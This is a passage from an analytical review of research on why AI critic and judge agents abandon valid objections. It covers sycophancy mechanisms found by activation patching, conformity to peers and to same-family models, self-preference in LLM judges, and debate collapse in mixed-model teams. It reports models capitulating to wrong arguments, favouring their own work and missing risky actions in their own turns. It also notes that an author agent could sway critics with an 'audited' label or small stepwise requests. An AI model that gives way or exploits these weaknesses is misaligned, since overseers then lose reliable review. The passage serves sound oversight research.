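Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for where in the model the peers' arguments take effect. A language model processes text through a series of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word, and the last list determines what the model writes next. Their method, activation patching, works as follows:

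1. Run the model on the question alone and save its activations.
2. Run it again with the peers' arguments, which usually make it answer wrongly.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer swap in the saved activations at the point where the answer is due.
4. Measure how much of the right answer's lost probability returns, then try another layer.

Swapping at layers 10 to 12 made no difference, because later layers could still draw on the peers' arguments. The right answer began to recover at layer 14, and swaps from layer 18 onwards restored about 97 per cent of its lost probability. A swap near the end is bound to restore the original answer, so the informative result is where the recovery starts and how quickly it finishes. The arguments evidently lower the right answer's probability between layers 14 and 18. In those layers, the effect came from attention, the part of each layer that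 draws information from elsewhere in the text. Mistral showed the same pattern.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) placed the effect of a single user's opinion in later layers. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B a stated opinion starts to have an effect around layer 12, and the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards. The two findings may describe different stages of one process. In Llama, the opinion is carried by a few attention heads, which are small units of the model's attention mechanism. The same heads were active when the opinion described an answer without using any of its words, so simple copying cannot explain this effect.

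A habit learned from approval training could work through the same layers, so the location alone doesn't explain why a model gives way. Chen and colleagues' comparison with the pretrained version is more informative. Seven of the ten most influential opinion heads were already among the top ten before tuning, but tuning more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. These results fit the idea that later training amplifies an existing tendency. They don't show that tuned models give way more often, because Chen and colleagues studied only questions on which the model did give way.

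Later training can also greatly reduce the behaviour. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same pretrained weights but newer tuning. Sycophancy fell roughly tenfold, while the internal structure associated with it barely changed.

Models may give way through more than one mechanism. Chen and colleagues found that largely different attention heads were responsible when a user asked only "Are you sure?", and some of these heads appeared to suppress the original answer.

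### Learning from others or fitting in

The psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for conformity in 1955. In informational conformity, people take others' answers as evidence of what is true. In normative conformity, they go along to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, and may still disagree in private. The distinction is useful for language models even if they want nothing, because the two kinds of conformity should respond to different changes in the exchange:

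| Change to the exchange | If the critic treats the rebuttal as information | If the critic goes along to fit in |
|---|---|---|
| The author won't see the critic's verdict | No difference | Fewer withdrawals |
| The author will rate the critic, or work with it again | No difference | More withdrawals |
| The author has inspected the files | More withdrawals | No difference |
| A separate judge privately asks the critic whether the leak is real | It now doubts the leak | It still believes in the leak |

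On factual questions, current models mostly behave as if they were treating a user's claim as evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A user's false claim changed the models' answers about as much when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. Claims from apparently reliable sources influenced the models more than the user's belief did. When a user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

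The private grader is good evidence that these models don't adjust their answers just to please whoever is present. It is weaker evidence against approval training as the original cause, because a habit of agreeing could persist when there is nobody to please. Models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from a user than when it came from a neutral third party.

Shapira and colleagues also found that deference and useful updating go together. Half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. For reliable sources, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 would probably capitulate less than Sonnet 5 as a critic, but these figures suggest that it would also make fewer justified concessions.

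Fitting in seems to matter more when there is no right answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), six models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, voted on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave each model a preference and said that other participants preferred the other fruit. Four of the six followed the others more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count towards its performance review. Five models also conformed more when the others had inspected the room, so the same models can show both normative and informational conformity.

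Giving way over a piece of fruit may be sensible, since so little is at stake. Bito and colleagues also report that the two kinds of conformity have different internal representations in the earlier layers of Llama 3.1 70B. But they compared the effect of a sentence about ballots with that of a sentence about wall colours and lighting, and those sentences would probably produce different activations even if the same mechanism produced both kinds of conformity.

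*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used a stricter test. It gave models private and public information that exactly cancelled out, so an agent interested only in the truth would have no reason to prefer either. The models favoured their private information in an investment task and the public information in a more uncertain legal task. The legal result could be a sign of conformity, though the models may just have misjudged the strength of the evidence.

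If these results carry over, critics would give way in factual disputes, such as one about a data leak, mostly because they overrate the author's reply as evidence. Fitting in would play a larger part in disputes about judgement. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied whether an author would see the critic's verdict.

How much the author asks for may matter too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models conformed readily to answers close to their own but hardly at all to distant ones. Ten other participants often had no more influence than five. The paper suggests that a series of small, plausible steps could make a model conform where one large step would fail. An author that asks a critic to call the leak a minor concern might therefore be more likely to succeed than one that denies the leak outright.

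## Does a model yield more to agents it believes are its own kind?

A critic may know or guess that the author runs on the same base model. If models defer more to agents of their own kind, pairing two copies of one model could make capitulation more likely, in addition to any effect of shared blind spots. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested part of this idea by changing only what a prompt said about the other agents. Models followed a wrong majority more than twice as often when the prompt described its members as models of their own family as when it described them as GPT models. About two thirds of that gap came from resisting outsiders, and the rest from extra deference to their own family.

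### The same wrong answer under different labels

The experiment adapts Asch's set-up for twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks include a text version of Asch's line test, science questions and logic puzzles. Each trial runs as follows:

1. The model answers a question alone. Only questions it gets right go further.
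2. In a new conversation, it sees the same question and the answers of seven scripted participants, who all give the same wrong letter without any reasons.
3. It answers again, with no record of its earlier answer.

The score is the share of these questions on which the model switches to the majority's letter. It averaged 13.3 per cent without labels.

In the labelled versions, the prompt included a sentence identifying the model's group, and each participant's answer had a group label. For example, a Llama model read that some participants were Llama models like itself and the others were GPT models. Another version divided the participants into AI assistants and humans, and a third into Group Blue and Group Green, with no explanation of the colours.

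| How the prompt divided the participants | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants or humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Conformity rose from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent when the majority was labelled as the model's own family, but this could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 6.7 points). The uncertainty comes largely from Llama 3.2 3B, which followed the unlabelled majority 40.8 per cent of the time, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent, and which conformed less under every label. Without it, the average rise is 4.4 points and statistically significant. A result that depends on excluding a model after seeing the data is not very convincing, but ten of the twelve models did conform more to their own family.

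The direct comparison between own-family and GPT majorities is stronger evidence, because both prompts contain labels. The difference is 9.5 points (6.8 to 12.1). But the twelve models come from only three families, so they are not twelve independent tests. The other family was also always GPT, so a model might be discounting GPT in particular.

The explanation may be more general, since the colours produced an even larger difference of 12.2 points and carry no information about who is likely to be right. If models yielded more to agents that were more likely to be right, some families would also show the opposite result. For example, a Llama with 3 billion parameters should yield more to a GPT model than to another small Llama.

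Soffer and colleagues think the effect most likely comes from training text, which contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting strangers. The prompts also resemble textbook experiments on group bias, so the models may have reproduced their usual results. If so, labels could matter less in a working system whose prompts don't mention groups. The effect was weaker in the models than in people. In the 1990 experiment that inspired this one, conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the majority belonged to the participant's group, and fell to 8 per cent when it didn't.

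The exception was human majorities, which the models followed about as often as unlabelled ones. Training to take human input seriously could explain this, or the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human.

### When one participant gives the right answer

Soffer and colleagues then had one of the seven participants give the right answer. Without labels, this ally made no clear difference on average (13.3 per cent conformity without an ally, 14.1 with one). With labels, the effect depended on which group the ally came from. These are the results for model families:

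| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own family | GPT ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own family | 16.4% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT | 6.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |

A correct answer from a GPT model made the models more likely to adopt their own family's wrong answer. The colours had a similar effect, raising conformity from 16.4 to 22.5 per cent. A human ally against an AI majority raised it from 17.4 to 20.0 per cent, but that result only just reaches statistical significance and the tests don't correct for multiple comparisons.

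A label may have more effect when there is another to compare it with. If all seven participants are Llama models, the label doesn't distinguish any of them, but it does if one is a GPT model. On a panel of critics, a valid objection could therefore backfire when it comes from the only critic labelled as an outsider. Suppose six critics from one family accept the rebuttal "we removed duplicates" and a GPT critic still objects. A seventh critic from the majority's family might then be more likely to accept the rebuttal than if nobody had objected.

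### Reasoning before answering

All the results so far come from models that had to answer with a single letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to explain their reasoning first, conformity to the unlabelled majority halved, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Conformity was 8.1 per cent for an own-family majority and 4.7 per cent for a GPT majority, and neither figure differs reliably from 6.7. A correct GPT ally no longer clearly increased conformity (8.4 per cent, compared with 8.1 without an ally).

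Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes most of the label effects. That is true of comparisons with the unlabelled baseline, but their direct comparison still shows a gap of 3.3 points between own-family and GPT majorities (1.5 to 5.1), about a third of the gap without reasoning. The gap for colours is about as large, while the one between AI and human majorities could be due to chance. The results with reasoning are the better guide to how a critic would behave, because a critic would normally reason about a rebuttal before responding.

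### Credentials can outweigh likeness

Soffer and colleagues also replaced the groups with safety credentials, so that some participants were "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" systems and others were not. When the prompt left out the model's own status, the model followed a wrong majority 19.6 per cent of the time if the majority had the credential and 6.2 per cent of the time if it did not.

The credential had more influence than belonging to the same group. Models that the prompt described as lacking the credential followed the majority 18.9 per cent of the time when the majority had it, and 11.8 per cent when the majority also lacked it. A safety audit is little evidence that an agent can solve a logic puzzle. An author that calls itself "audited" might gain more from that word than from sharing the critic's base model. This may apply only to critics that answer without reasoning, since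 the test had no reasoning condition.

### One peer instead of seven

None of these experiments used peers that shared the model's weights. The scripted answers were the same under every label, so the results show how a model responds to a prompt describing others as similar to it. Real copies may also make the same mistakes and find the same arguments convincing, however they are labeled. The pressure also came from seven participants giving answer letters without reasons, rather than from one author arguing its case.

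*Truth or Tribe* includes a test with just one peer, although the similarity is between invented characters and not between base models. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 8B play people such as a 35-year-old software engineer. A peer with a similar or a dissimilar character then gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the model's error rate rose by these amounts:

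| Model | After a similar peer's answer | After a dissimilar peer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 points | 14.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.7 points | 17.5 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.0 points | 41.4 points |

A wrong answer from a similar peer did more damage than one from a dissimilar peer in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by 0.4 to 8.1 points. But in most combinations, the dissimilar peer did more than half as much damage as the similar one. If an author's similarity to its critic has the same effect, it adds to the risk of capitulation, but most of that risk exists without it.

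(The rise in errors is a safer measure than the adoption rates that Lei and colleagues also report. They say they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. Every adopted answer would then be a new error, yet GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's answer 38.3 per cent of the time while its errors rose by only 20.1 points. The adoption rates therefore seem to include questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.)

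Similarity mattered much more when two peers disagreed. Each gave a different wrong answer, and when their characters were as far apart as possible, GPT-4o chose the similar peer's answer 20.8 percentage points more often on MMLU-Pro. The difference was 20.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 35.5 for Qwen3 8B, and was close to zero when Lei and colleagues removed the character descriptions. Expertise could explain the preference in single cases, such as a software engineer who trusts a data scientist over an artist, but such effects should roughly cancel out over a wide range of characters.

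The preference also made models ignore good corrections. With the most dissimilar pairs, DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro when the similar peer was right. It scored 60.2 per cent when the dissimilar peer was right, slightly below the 61.5 per cent it scored when both peers were wrong. A critic that discounts an outsider may therefore capitulate less but also concede less often when the outsider is right. Soffer and colleagues' experiment couldn't test for this second effect, because every majority in it was wrong.

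The bias may be fairly easy to reduce. On MMLU-Pro, telling GPT-4o to judge answers by their factual correctness, regardless of any similarity to the peer, worked better than two longer procedures that made it argue several sides. Across 57 academic subjects, the bias was stronger where GPT-4o was less accurate (correlation −0.70).

### Recognising a text without a label

Removing labels may not hide the author's identity if the critic can recognise its own model's writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and asked each model which summary it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two weaker models often failed to tell their own summaries from those of stronger models.

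Models were worse at recognizing their own writing when they saw only one summary, which is closer to a critic's situation. In that setting, GPT-4 very rarely identified any text as its own, including text it had written.

A model may still respond differently to its own text without identifying it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models were about the next word (or part of a word) as they read. The measure is entropy,

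$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 if two words are equally likely. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model.

The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show it, so later training must have produced it. In the tuned version, the difference remained when the text appeared in the user's part of the conversation, which is where a critic would often find the author's reply.

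G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. It often answered correctly, but it relied on a different internal mechanism from the one behind the drop in entropy. A critic could therefore process an author's text differently even if it answers that it doesn't recognise the author. That wouldn't make it more likely to agree, since a model can assign high probability to its next word while writing a harsh criticism. The experiment did not involve judging anyone's work or responding to a rebuttal.

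### Do judges favour their own work?

Panickssery and colleagues found that the three models tended to prefer their own summaries. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own writing, the preference rose and fell with that ability. On one of two sets of news articles, swapping the labels on the summaries also made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the one wrongly labelled as theirs. Swapping the labels had no clear effect on the other set.

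Newer work suggests that much of the apparent self-preference comes from question difficulty. When a question is hard, a judge may choose another model's wrong answer as often as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares the two rates on the same questions. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 30 per cent of the time and for a similar model's 27 per cent, only the difference of 3 percentage points counts as self-preference.

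In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the models' average preference for their own choices was 0.003 points.

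The judges showed a preference again once the sets were labelled. They scored sets labelled "your own selection" about 4.9 on average and sets labelled as another language model's 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten scored the self-labelled sets higher. The judges are current or recent models, so the influence of labels isn't limited to the small models that Soffer and colleagues tested.

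These choices had no style, so the evidence doesn't rule out a preference based on style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites studies in which judges favoured their own model family, including one that adjusted for text quality. It cites another in which judges favoured models that behaved similarly to them.

### Favouring the author's work is not the same as giving in

A critic that favours its own model's work may raise fewer objections before any rebuttal. Suppose a paper has ten real flaws. A critic from another model family raises eight and wrongly withdraws two, a capitulation rate of 25 per cent. A critic from the author's family raises five and wrongly withdraws one. Its capitulation rate is only 20 per cent, but its final list contains four real flaws instead of six.

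Self-preference could even protect an objection during the dispute, because the critic wrote it. A preference for familiar text would favour the objection if the author runs on another model, but neither side if author and critic share a base model, because the rebuttal would then be familiar too. This would make same-model critics more likely to capitulate, but none of these studies tested it. A direct test could give critics the same valid and invalid objections, vary whether their own model or another wrote the rebuttal, and label the rebuttal's source truthfully or falsely.

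Where the text appears may also matter. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models more often failed to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Simply stating that the same model had produced the action did not have this effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo's tuned models likewise gave way more often to arguments presented as their own earlier replies.

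When the author and critic have separate conversations, the objection appears in the critic's own turn and the rebuttal comes from outside, which should favour the objection. That advantage could disappear if one model writes the work, criticises it and answers the criticism in a single conversation, because all three texts then appear as its own.

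## Does a critic on a different base model hold out better?

A critic on a different base model might hold out better, but the evidence is weak. In most debates between two agents, mixed-model pairs settled on the right answer slightly more often than same-model pairs, but larger mixed teams had no consistent advantage. None of these debates had an author rebutting an objection. There is better evidence that a critic on a different model finds errors that a critic on the author's model misses, though some of that benefit may come from using a more capable critic.

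### Two effects of sharing a model

An author and a critic on the same base model may share a mistaken assumption. Suppose the author deleted exact copies of its records and assumes this rules out a leak. If the critic assumes the same, it will see "we removed duplicates" as a complete answer, however carefully it reasons.

A belief the critic shares with the author can also keep it from objecting at all. A critic that treats deleting exact copies as enough may never look for near-copies, so it has no objection to withdraw. Capitulation rates capture a shared mistake only when the rebuttal introduces it, as when a critic has found matching records but accepts the author's bad reason for ignoring them.

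The other effect is drift back to the model's usual answer. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the author and critic share a model that says yes 30 per cent of the time when asked whether records leaked. If the author denies the leak and the critic objects, the critic is giving the model's rarer answer. When it has to answer again, it may return to the usual one even if the rebuttal was unconvincing.

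To measure the effect of the rebuttal, we have to subtract this drift. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Drops a valid objection when merely asked again | Drops it after the rebuttal | Due to the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on the author's model | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Critic on another model | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The rebuttal had the same effect on both critics, but measuring only withdrawals after the rebuttal would make the second critic look much better at resisting arguments. The second critic is still the better choice here, because it keeps 65 per cent of its valid objections, compared with 35 per cent for the first. Training the first critic to resist bad arguments would address only 15 of the 65 percentage points it loses.

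Drift doesn't always favour a critic on another model, because that model's usual answer might also be that there is no leak. Drift can help when it makes a critic drop a wrong objection that it raised by chance.

In one of Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, drift could explain nearly all the lost answers. In the last round on GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B agents abandoned 6.9 per cent of their correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, compared with 6.2 per cent for agents that saw only their own previous answer. But drift can also account for only a small share of changed answers, as in the test described earlier, where a bare "Are you sure?" changed far fewer answers than a false assertion did.

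### Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models do make different mistakes, but less often than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, HELM. When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, according to the summary in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

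Some of the closest matches were between related models. Llama 3.1 70B and a larger Llama model that also handles images gave the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. But the figure was 99.87 per cent for Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between those two. An author and a critic from different companies could therefore still make nearly identical mistakes.

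The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. Mixing models may therefore help less as the models improve, although better models also make fewer mistakes to share.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. This may not be comparable with the 60 per cent from HELM, because it seems to describe whole groups of failing models rather than pairs. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.

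At least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of the same questions. A varied panel of critics may therefore include one that detects the problem, but the panel will discard that critic's objection if it settles disputes by majority vote.

According to *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), a theoretical framework by Estornell and Liu (2024) shows that debates between models can become echo chambers, where a majority that shares a misconception can suppress a correct minority.

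The copying model described earlier, in which each agent repeats a randomly chosen answer from the last round, shows how this could happen. If eight of ten agents start with the same wrong answer and two with the right one, the group ends up unanimously wrong 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose five of the ten run on a second base model that doesn't share the misconception, and those five start with the right answer while the other five start with the wrong one. The group then ends up unanimously wrong 50 per cent of the time. The mixed group does better although its agents are just as ready to copy. If the second base model has the same misconception, mixing makes no difference.

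### Same-model and mixed debates

Yao and colleagues compared same-model and mixed teams using Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and Qwen3 32B (2025), with Qwen's extended reasoning turned off. The questions were 1,000 from MMLU Pro and the validation set of CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense. Each debate lasted five rounds. The table shows the results without a judge.

| Team | MMLU Pro: collapse | MMLU Pro: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: collapse | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
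|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 62.7% | 66.6% | 81.7% | 83.6% |
| Two Llama | 62.1% | 62.0% | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 55.3% | 65.8% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Three Qwen | 31.7% | 72.1% | 43.4% | 85.6% |
| Three Llama | 36.6% | 65.2% | 49.4% | 84.5% |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 27.5% | 73.0% | 43.3% | 85.9% |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 33.3% | 70.4% | 51.6% | 84.9% |

The mixed pair had the lowest collapse rate of the three pairs on both question sets. On MMLU Pro its rate was about seven points below the others, but that gap could easily be due to chance. Yao and colleagues' analysis suggests that about 10 per cent of all MMLU Pro questions ended in collapse for each same-model pair. At a collapse rate of 62 per cent, that implies each of those pairs had only about 160 disagreements in which one agent was right.

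Even if the gap is real, mixed pairs could collapse less often because their agents with wrong answers concede more readily, not because their agents with right answers hold out better. A pair without a judge avoids collapse only if the right agent keeps its answer and the wrong agent changes.

Same-model and mixed-model pairs also disagree about different questions. Two copies of Qwen mostly disagree on questions Qwen can't reliably answer correctly, because on the others both copies will give the same answer. Qwen and Llama can also disagree because only one of them can reliably answer correctly, and those disagreements should be easier to settle.

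On CommonsenseQA, the mixed pair had the lowest collapse rate but also the lowest accuracy. This can happen if different models disagree more often than two copies of one model. Suppose that on 100 questions a same-model pair has 5 disagreements with one agent right and fails to resolve 82 per cent of them. It loses about 4 questions. A mixed pair with 10 such disagreements and a collapse rate of 80 per cent loses 8. (All three pairs also scored below a single agent, which got 85.0 per cent with Llama and 85.5 with Qwen.)

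Adding a third agent lowered the collapse rate in every case, which Yao and colleagues interpret as greater resilience to sycophancy. But when three agents disagree, two may already be right, and the third then reaches the right answer by conforming to the majority. The collapse rate could therefore fall even if no agent became more resistant to sycophancy.

Mixing base models had no consistent effect in these larger teams. A team of two Qwens and one Llama did slightly better than three Qwens on MMLU Pro and about the same on CommonsenseQA. A team of one Qwen and two Llamas had the highest collapse rate of any three-agent team on CommonsenseQA.

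Yao and colleagues also ran debates in which a Qwen judge chose between the agents' answers. With the judge, the mixed pair's collapse rate on CommonsenseQA was 35.5 per cent, compared with about 41 for both same-model pairs. On MMLU Pro its rate was 41.6 per cent, between 36.8 for two Llamas and 45.8 for two Qwens. With a judge and three agents, a mixed team had the highest rate on each question set (51.3 and 59.1 per cent). Across all the debates, with and without a judge, a mixed team had a lower collapse rate than both same-model teams of its size in 5 of 12 comparisons.

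### Echoing and personas

Yao and colleagues attribute the collapses to sycophancy. On CommonsenseQA, they found a correlation of 0.90 between the rate at which right answers disappeared and GPT-5-mini's rating of how much the agents echoed one another. For judges, the correlation between wrong decisions and echoing was 0.64.

The first correlation is partly built in, because an agent that gives up a right answer in a two-agent debate will usually adopt the other agent's wrong one. The instructions to GPT-5-mini list changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as a sign of sycophancy. An agent that drifted back to its model's usual answer could look much the same in the transcript, especially if its partner had given that answer. The correlation therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from drift.

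Yao and colleagues then varied the agents' behaviour with eight personas, from a "troublemaker" that prioritises independent reasoning to a "peacemaker" that prioritises agreement. Including agents without a persona, they tested all 45 combinations for each same-model pair and all 81 for the mixed pair.

On CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 82.0 to 83.9 per cent for a pair of Qwens and from 79.0 to 82.1 per cent for the mixed pair. The Qwen pair did worst when both models were peacemakers, and the mixed pair did best when both were troublemakers. Yao and colleagues conclude that personas matter more in mixed teams. They may be right, but the mixed pair also had almost twice as many persona combinations, which makes extreme scores more likely. The mixed pair's best score was only 0.1 points above the Qwen pair's worst, so the choice of models mattered more here than the personas.

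### Mixed teams of ten

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams alongside the same-model teams described earlier. One had five Qwen2.5 7B and five Llama 3.1 8B agents, and the other had five Llama and five Ministral 3 8B agents. They describe these tests as a single run of 100 questions per set, but they report scores such as 33.7 per cent, which aren't possible with 100 questions.

After debate, the team that mixed Qwen and Llama scored only 33.7 per cent on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8 for ten Qwens and 39.3 for ten Llamas. Conformity can't be the main reason for the mixed team's low score, because the team scored only 35.0 per cent with self-correction, in which the agents never read one another's answers.

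The runs may have differed in more than the teams' base models. Before any discussion, at least one agent in the mixed team was right on 19.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 39.7 per cent for the Qwen team and 45.3 per cent for the Llama team. A team of five Qwen and five Llama agents should not normally do so much worse than either single-model team.

It is safer to compare debate with self-correction in the same team. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the team gained or lost by debating.

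| Team | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen only | −2.2 | −6.0 |
| Llama only | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Ministral only | −27.6 | −3.3 |
| Qwen and Llama | −1.3 | −3.4 |
| Llama and Ministral | +12.0 | −6.5 |

Most of the differences between mixed and same-model teams are too small to mean much. The exception is the mixed team of Llama and Ministral on GSM-Hard, which reached 62.0 per cent after debate, far more than ten copies of either model. Ten Ministral agents had lost most of their right answers when they debated each other. Perhaps Llama's answers disrupted the Ministral agents less, but the experiment doesn't show why the mixed team did better, and there was no similar gain on MMLU-Hard.

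Reading one another's answers led to about as much agreement in the mixed teams as in the same-model teams. In the mixed teams, between 65 and 85 per cent of agents ended with the most common answer among their peers, compared with 27 to 86 per cent in the same-model teams. As before, these figures include agents that held the common answer all along. Agents switched from wrong to right at a higher rate than from right to wrong in all four mixed tests, although the paper's text states the opposite for MMLU-Hard.

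For a panel of critics that reports every objection, it matters more whether any agent still has the right answer. On MMLU-Hard, at least one agent in the Qwen and Llama team was right on 74.7 per cent of questions at the start. This share fell to 65.0 per cent after debate, but rose to 81.3 per cent when the agents self-corrected instead. The Llama and Ministral team started at 73.5 per cent and went to 65.5 per cent with debate or 85.0 per cent with self-correction. Debate therefore eliminated some right answers even in teams that mixed models.

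### More varied opinions

Mixing models can have a much clearer effect when there is no right answer. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) simulated debates about child welfare and housing policy. Seven evaluators, each guided by a value such as security or simplicity, read the arguments and ranked three options. When all seven ran on one small model, they tended to choose the same option. Running each on a different model reduced a measure of first-choice concentration from 70.9 to 46.1 per cent for child welfare and from 46.0 to 22.9 per cent for housing.

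The evaluators never saw one another's rankings, so they could not give in to each other. The result shows that different models start with more varied opinions. This variety could help a panel of critics find more problems, but the result doesn't show that the critics would defend their criticisms in an argument.

Some of the variety may also come from models that don't follow instructions well. Three evaluators on different models were all asked to prioritise security. Claude Sonnet 4 rated from 0 to 1 how well each evaluator's reasoning fitted that value. One averaged about 0.97, and another, which often drifted into arguments about performance, averaged about 0.59.

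An abandoned version of the system came closer to testing whether evaluators give in. Sela showed the evaluators summaries of one another's criticisms and asked them to reconsider. They tended to move to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that none of them had initially chosen. A critic could similarly respond to a rebuttal by switching to an objection the author hasn't yet disputed.

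Sela also cites a study by Fang and colleagues in which mixing models did not reduce convergence on tasks with right answers. That finding fits the results for mixed teams of ten better than those for pairs.

### Is it a different critic or a better one?

Replacing a same-model critic with one on another model usually changes the critic's ability as well. A more capable critic may defend a valid objection better simply because it can check the author's argument. Mixed teams could therefore look better or worse depending on whether the new critic is stronger or weaker than the one it replaced.

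Code review shows that the comparison can be misleading. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's, without running code, and submitted a final version. The table shows how many final versions passed hidden tests.

| Written by | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
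|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 | 98 |

Using a different model as the reviewer helped with GPT-5.5's solutions but hurt with Claude's. Across both sets of solutions, reviews by the writer's own model led to 204 passing programs, and reviews by the other model led to 200. Claude's reviews led to 210 and GPT-5.5's to 194, so the choice of reviewer mattered more than whether it differed from the writer.

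Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the two models' abilities from the direction of review. The two agents also never argued. The reviewer always wrote the final program, so nobody could reject a bad change. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's failing solutions and broke 13 that worked. An author that could reply might have saved some of those 13, but only if the reviewer conceded.

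The debates have the same problem, because Qwen3 32B was more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU Pro when each worked alone (66.5 against 62.9 per cent). Replacing one of three Llamas with a Qwen therefore adds a model that is better as well as different, while replacing a Qwen with a Llama adds a weaker one. Yao and colleagues' collapse rates on MMLU Pro fell slightly in both cases. On CommonsenseQA, replacing a Llama raised the rate by two points and replacing a Qwen made almost no difference.

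### What a second model finds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* compared reviewers before any rebuttal. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of Korean-language code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and a new session of Claude reviewed them.

Two reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But on the 29 pieces with complete results, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's ability may therefore explain much of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model also from another company, scored no better overall than Claude did in a new session.

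Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, for a combined total of 85 different errors. If their misses had been unrelated, the combined total should have been about 96. This shortfall could arise without a shared misconception, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find.

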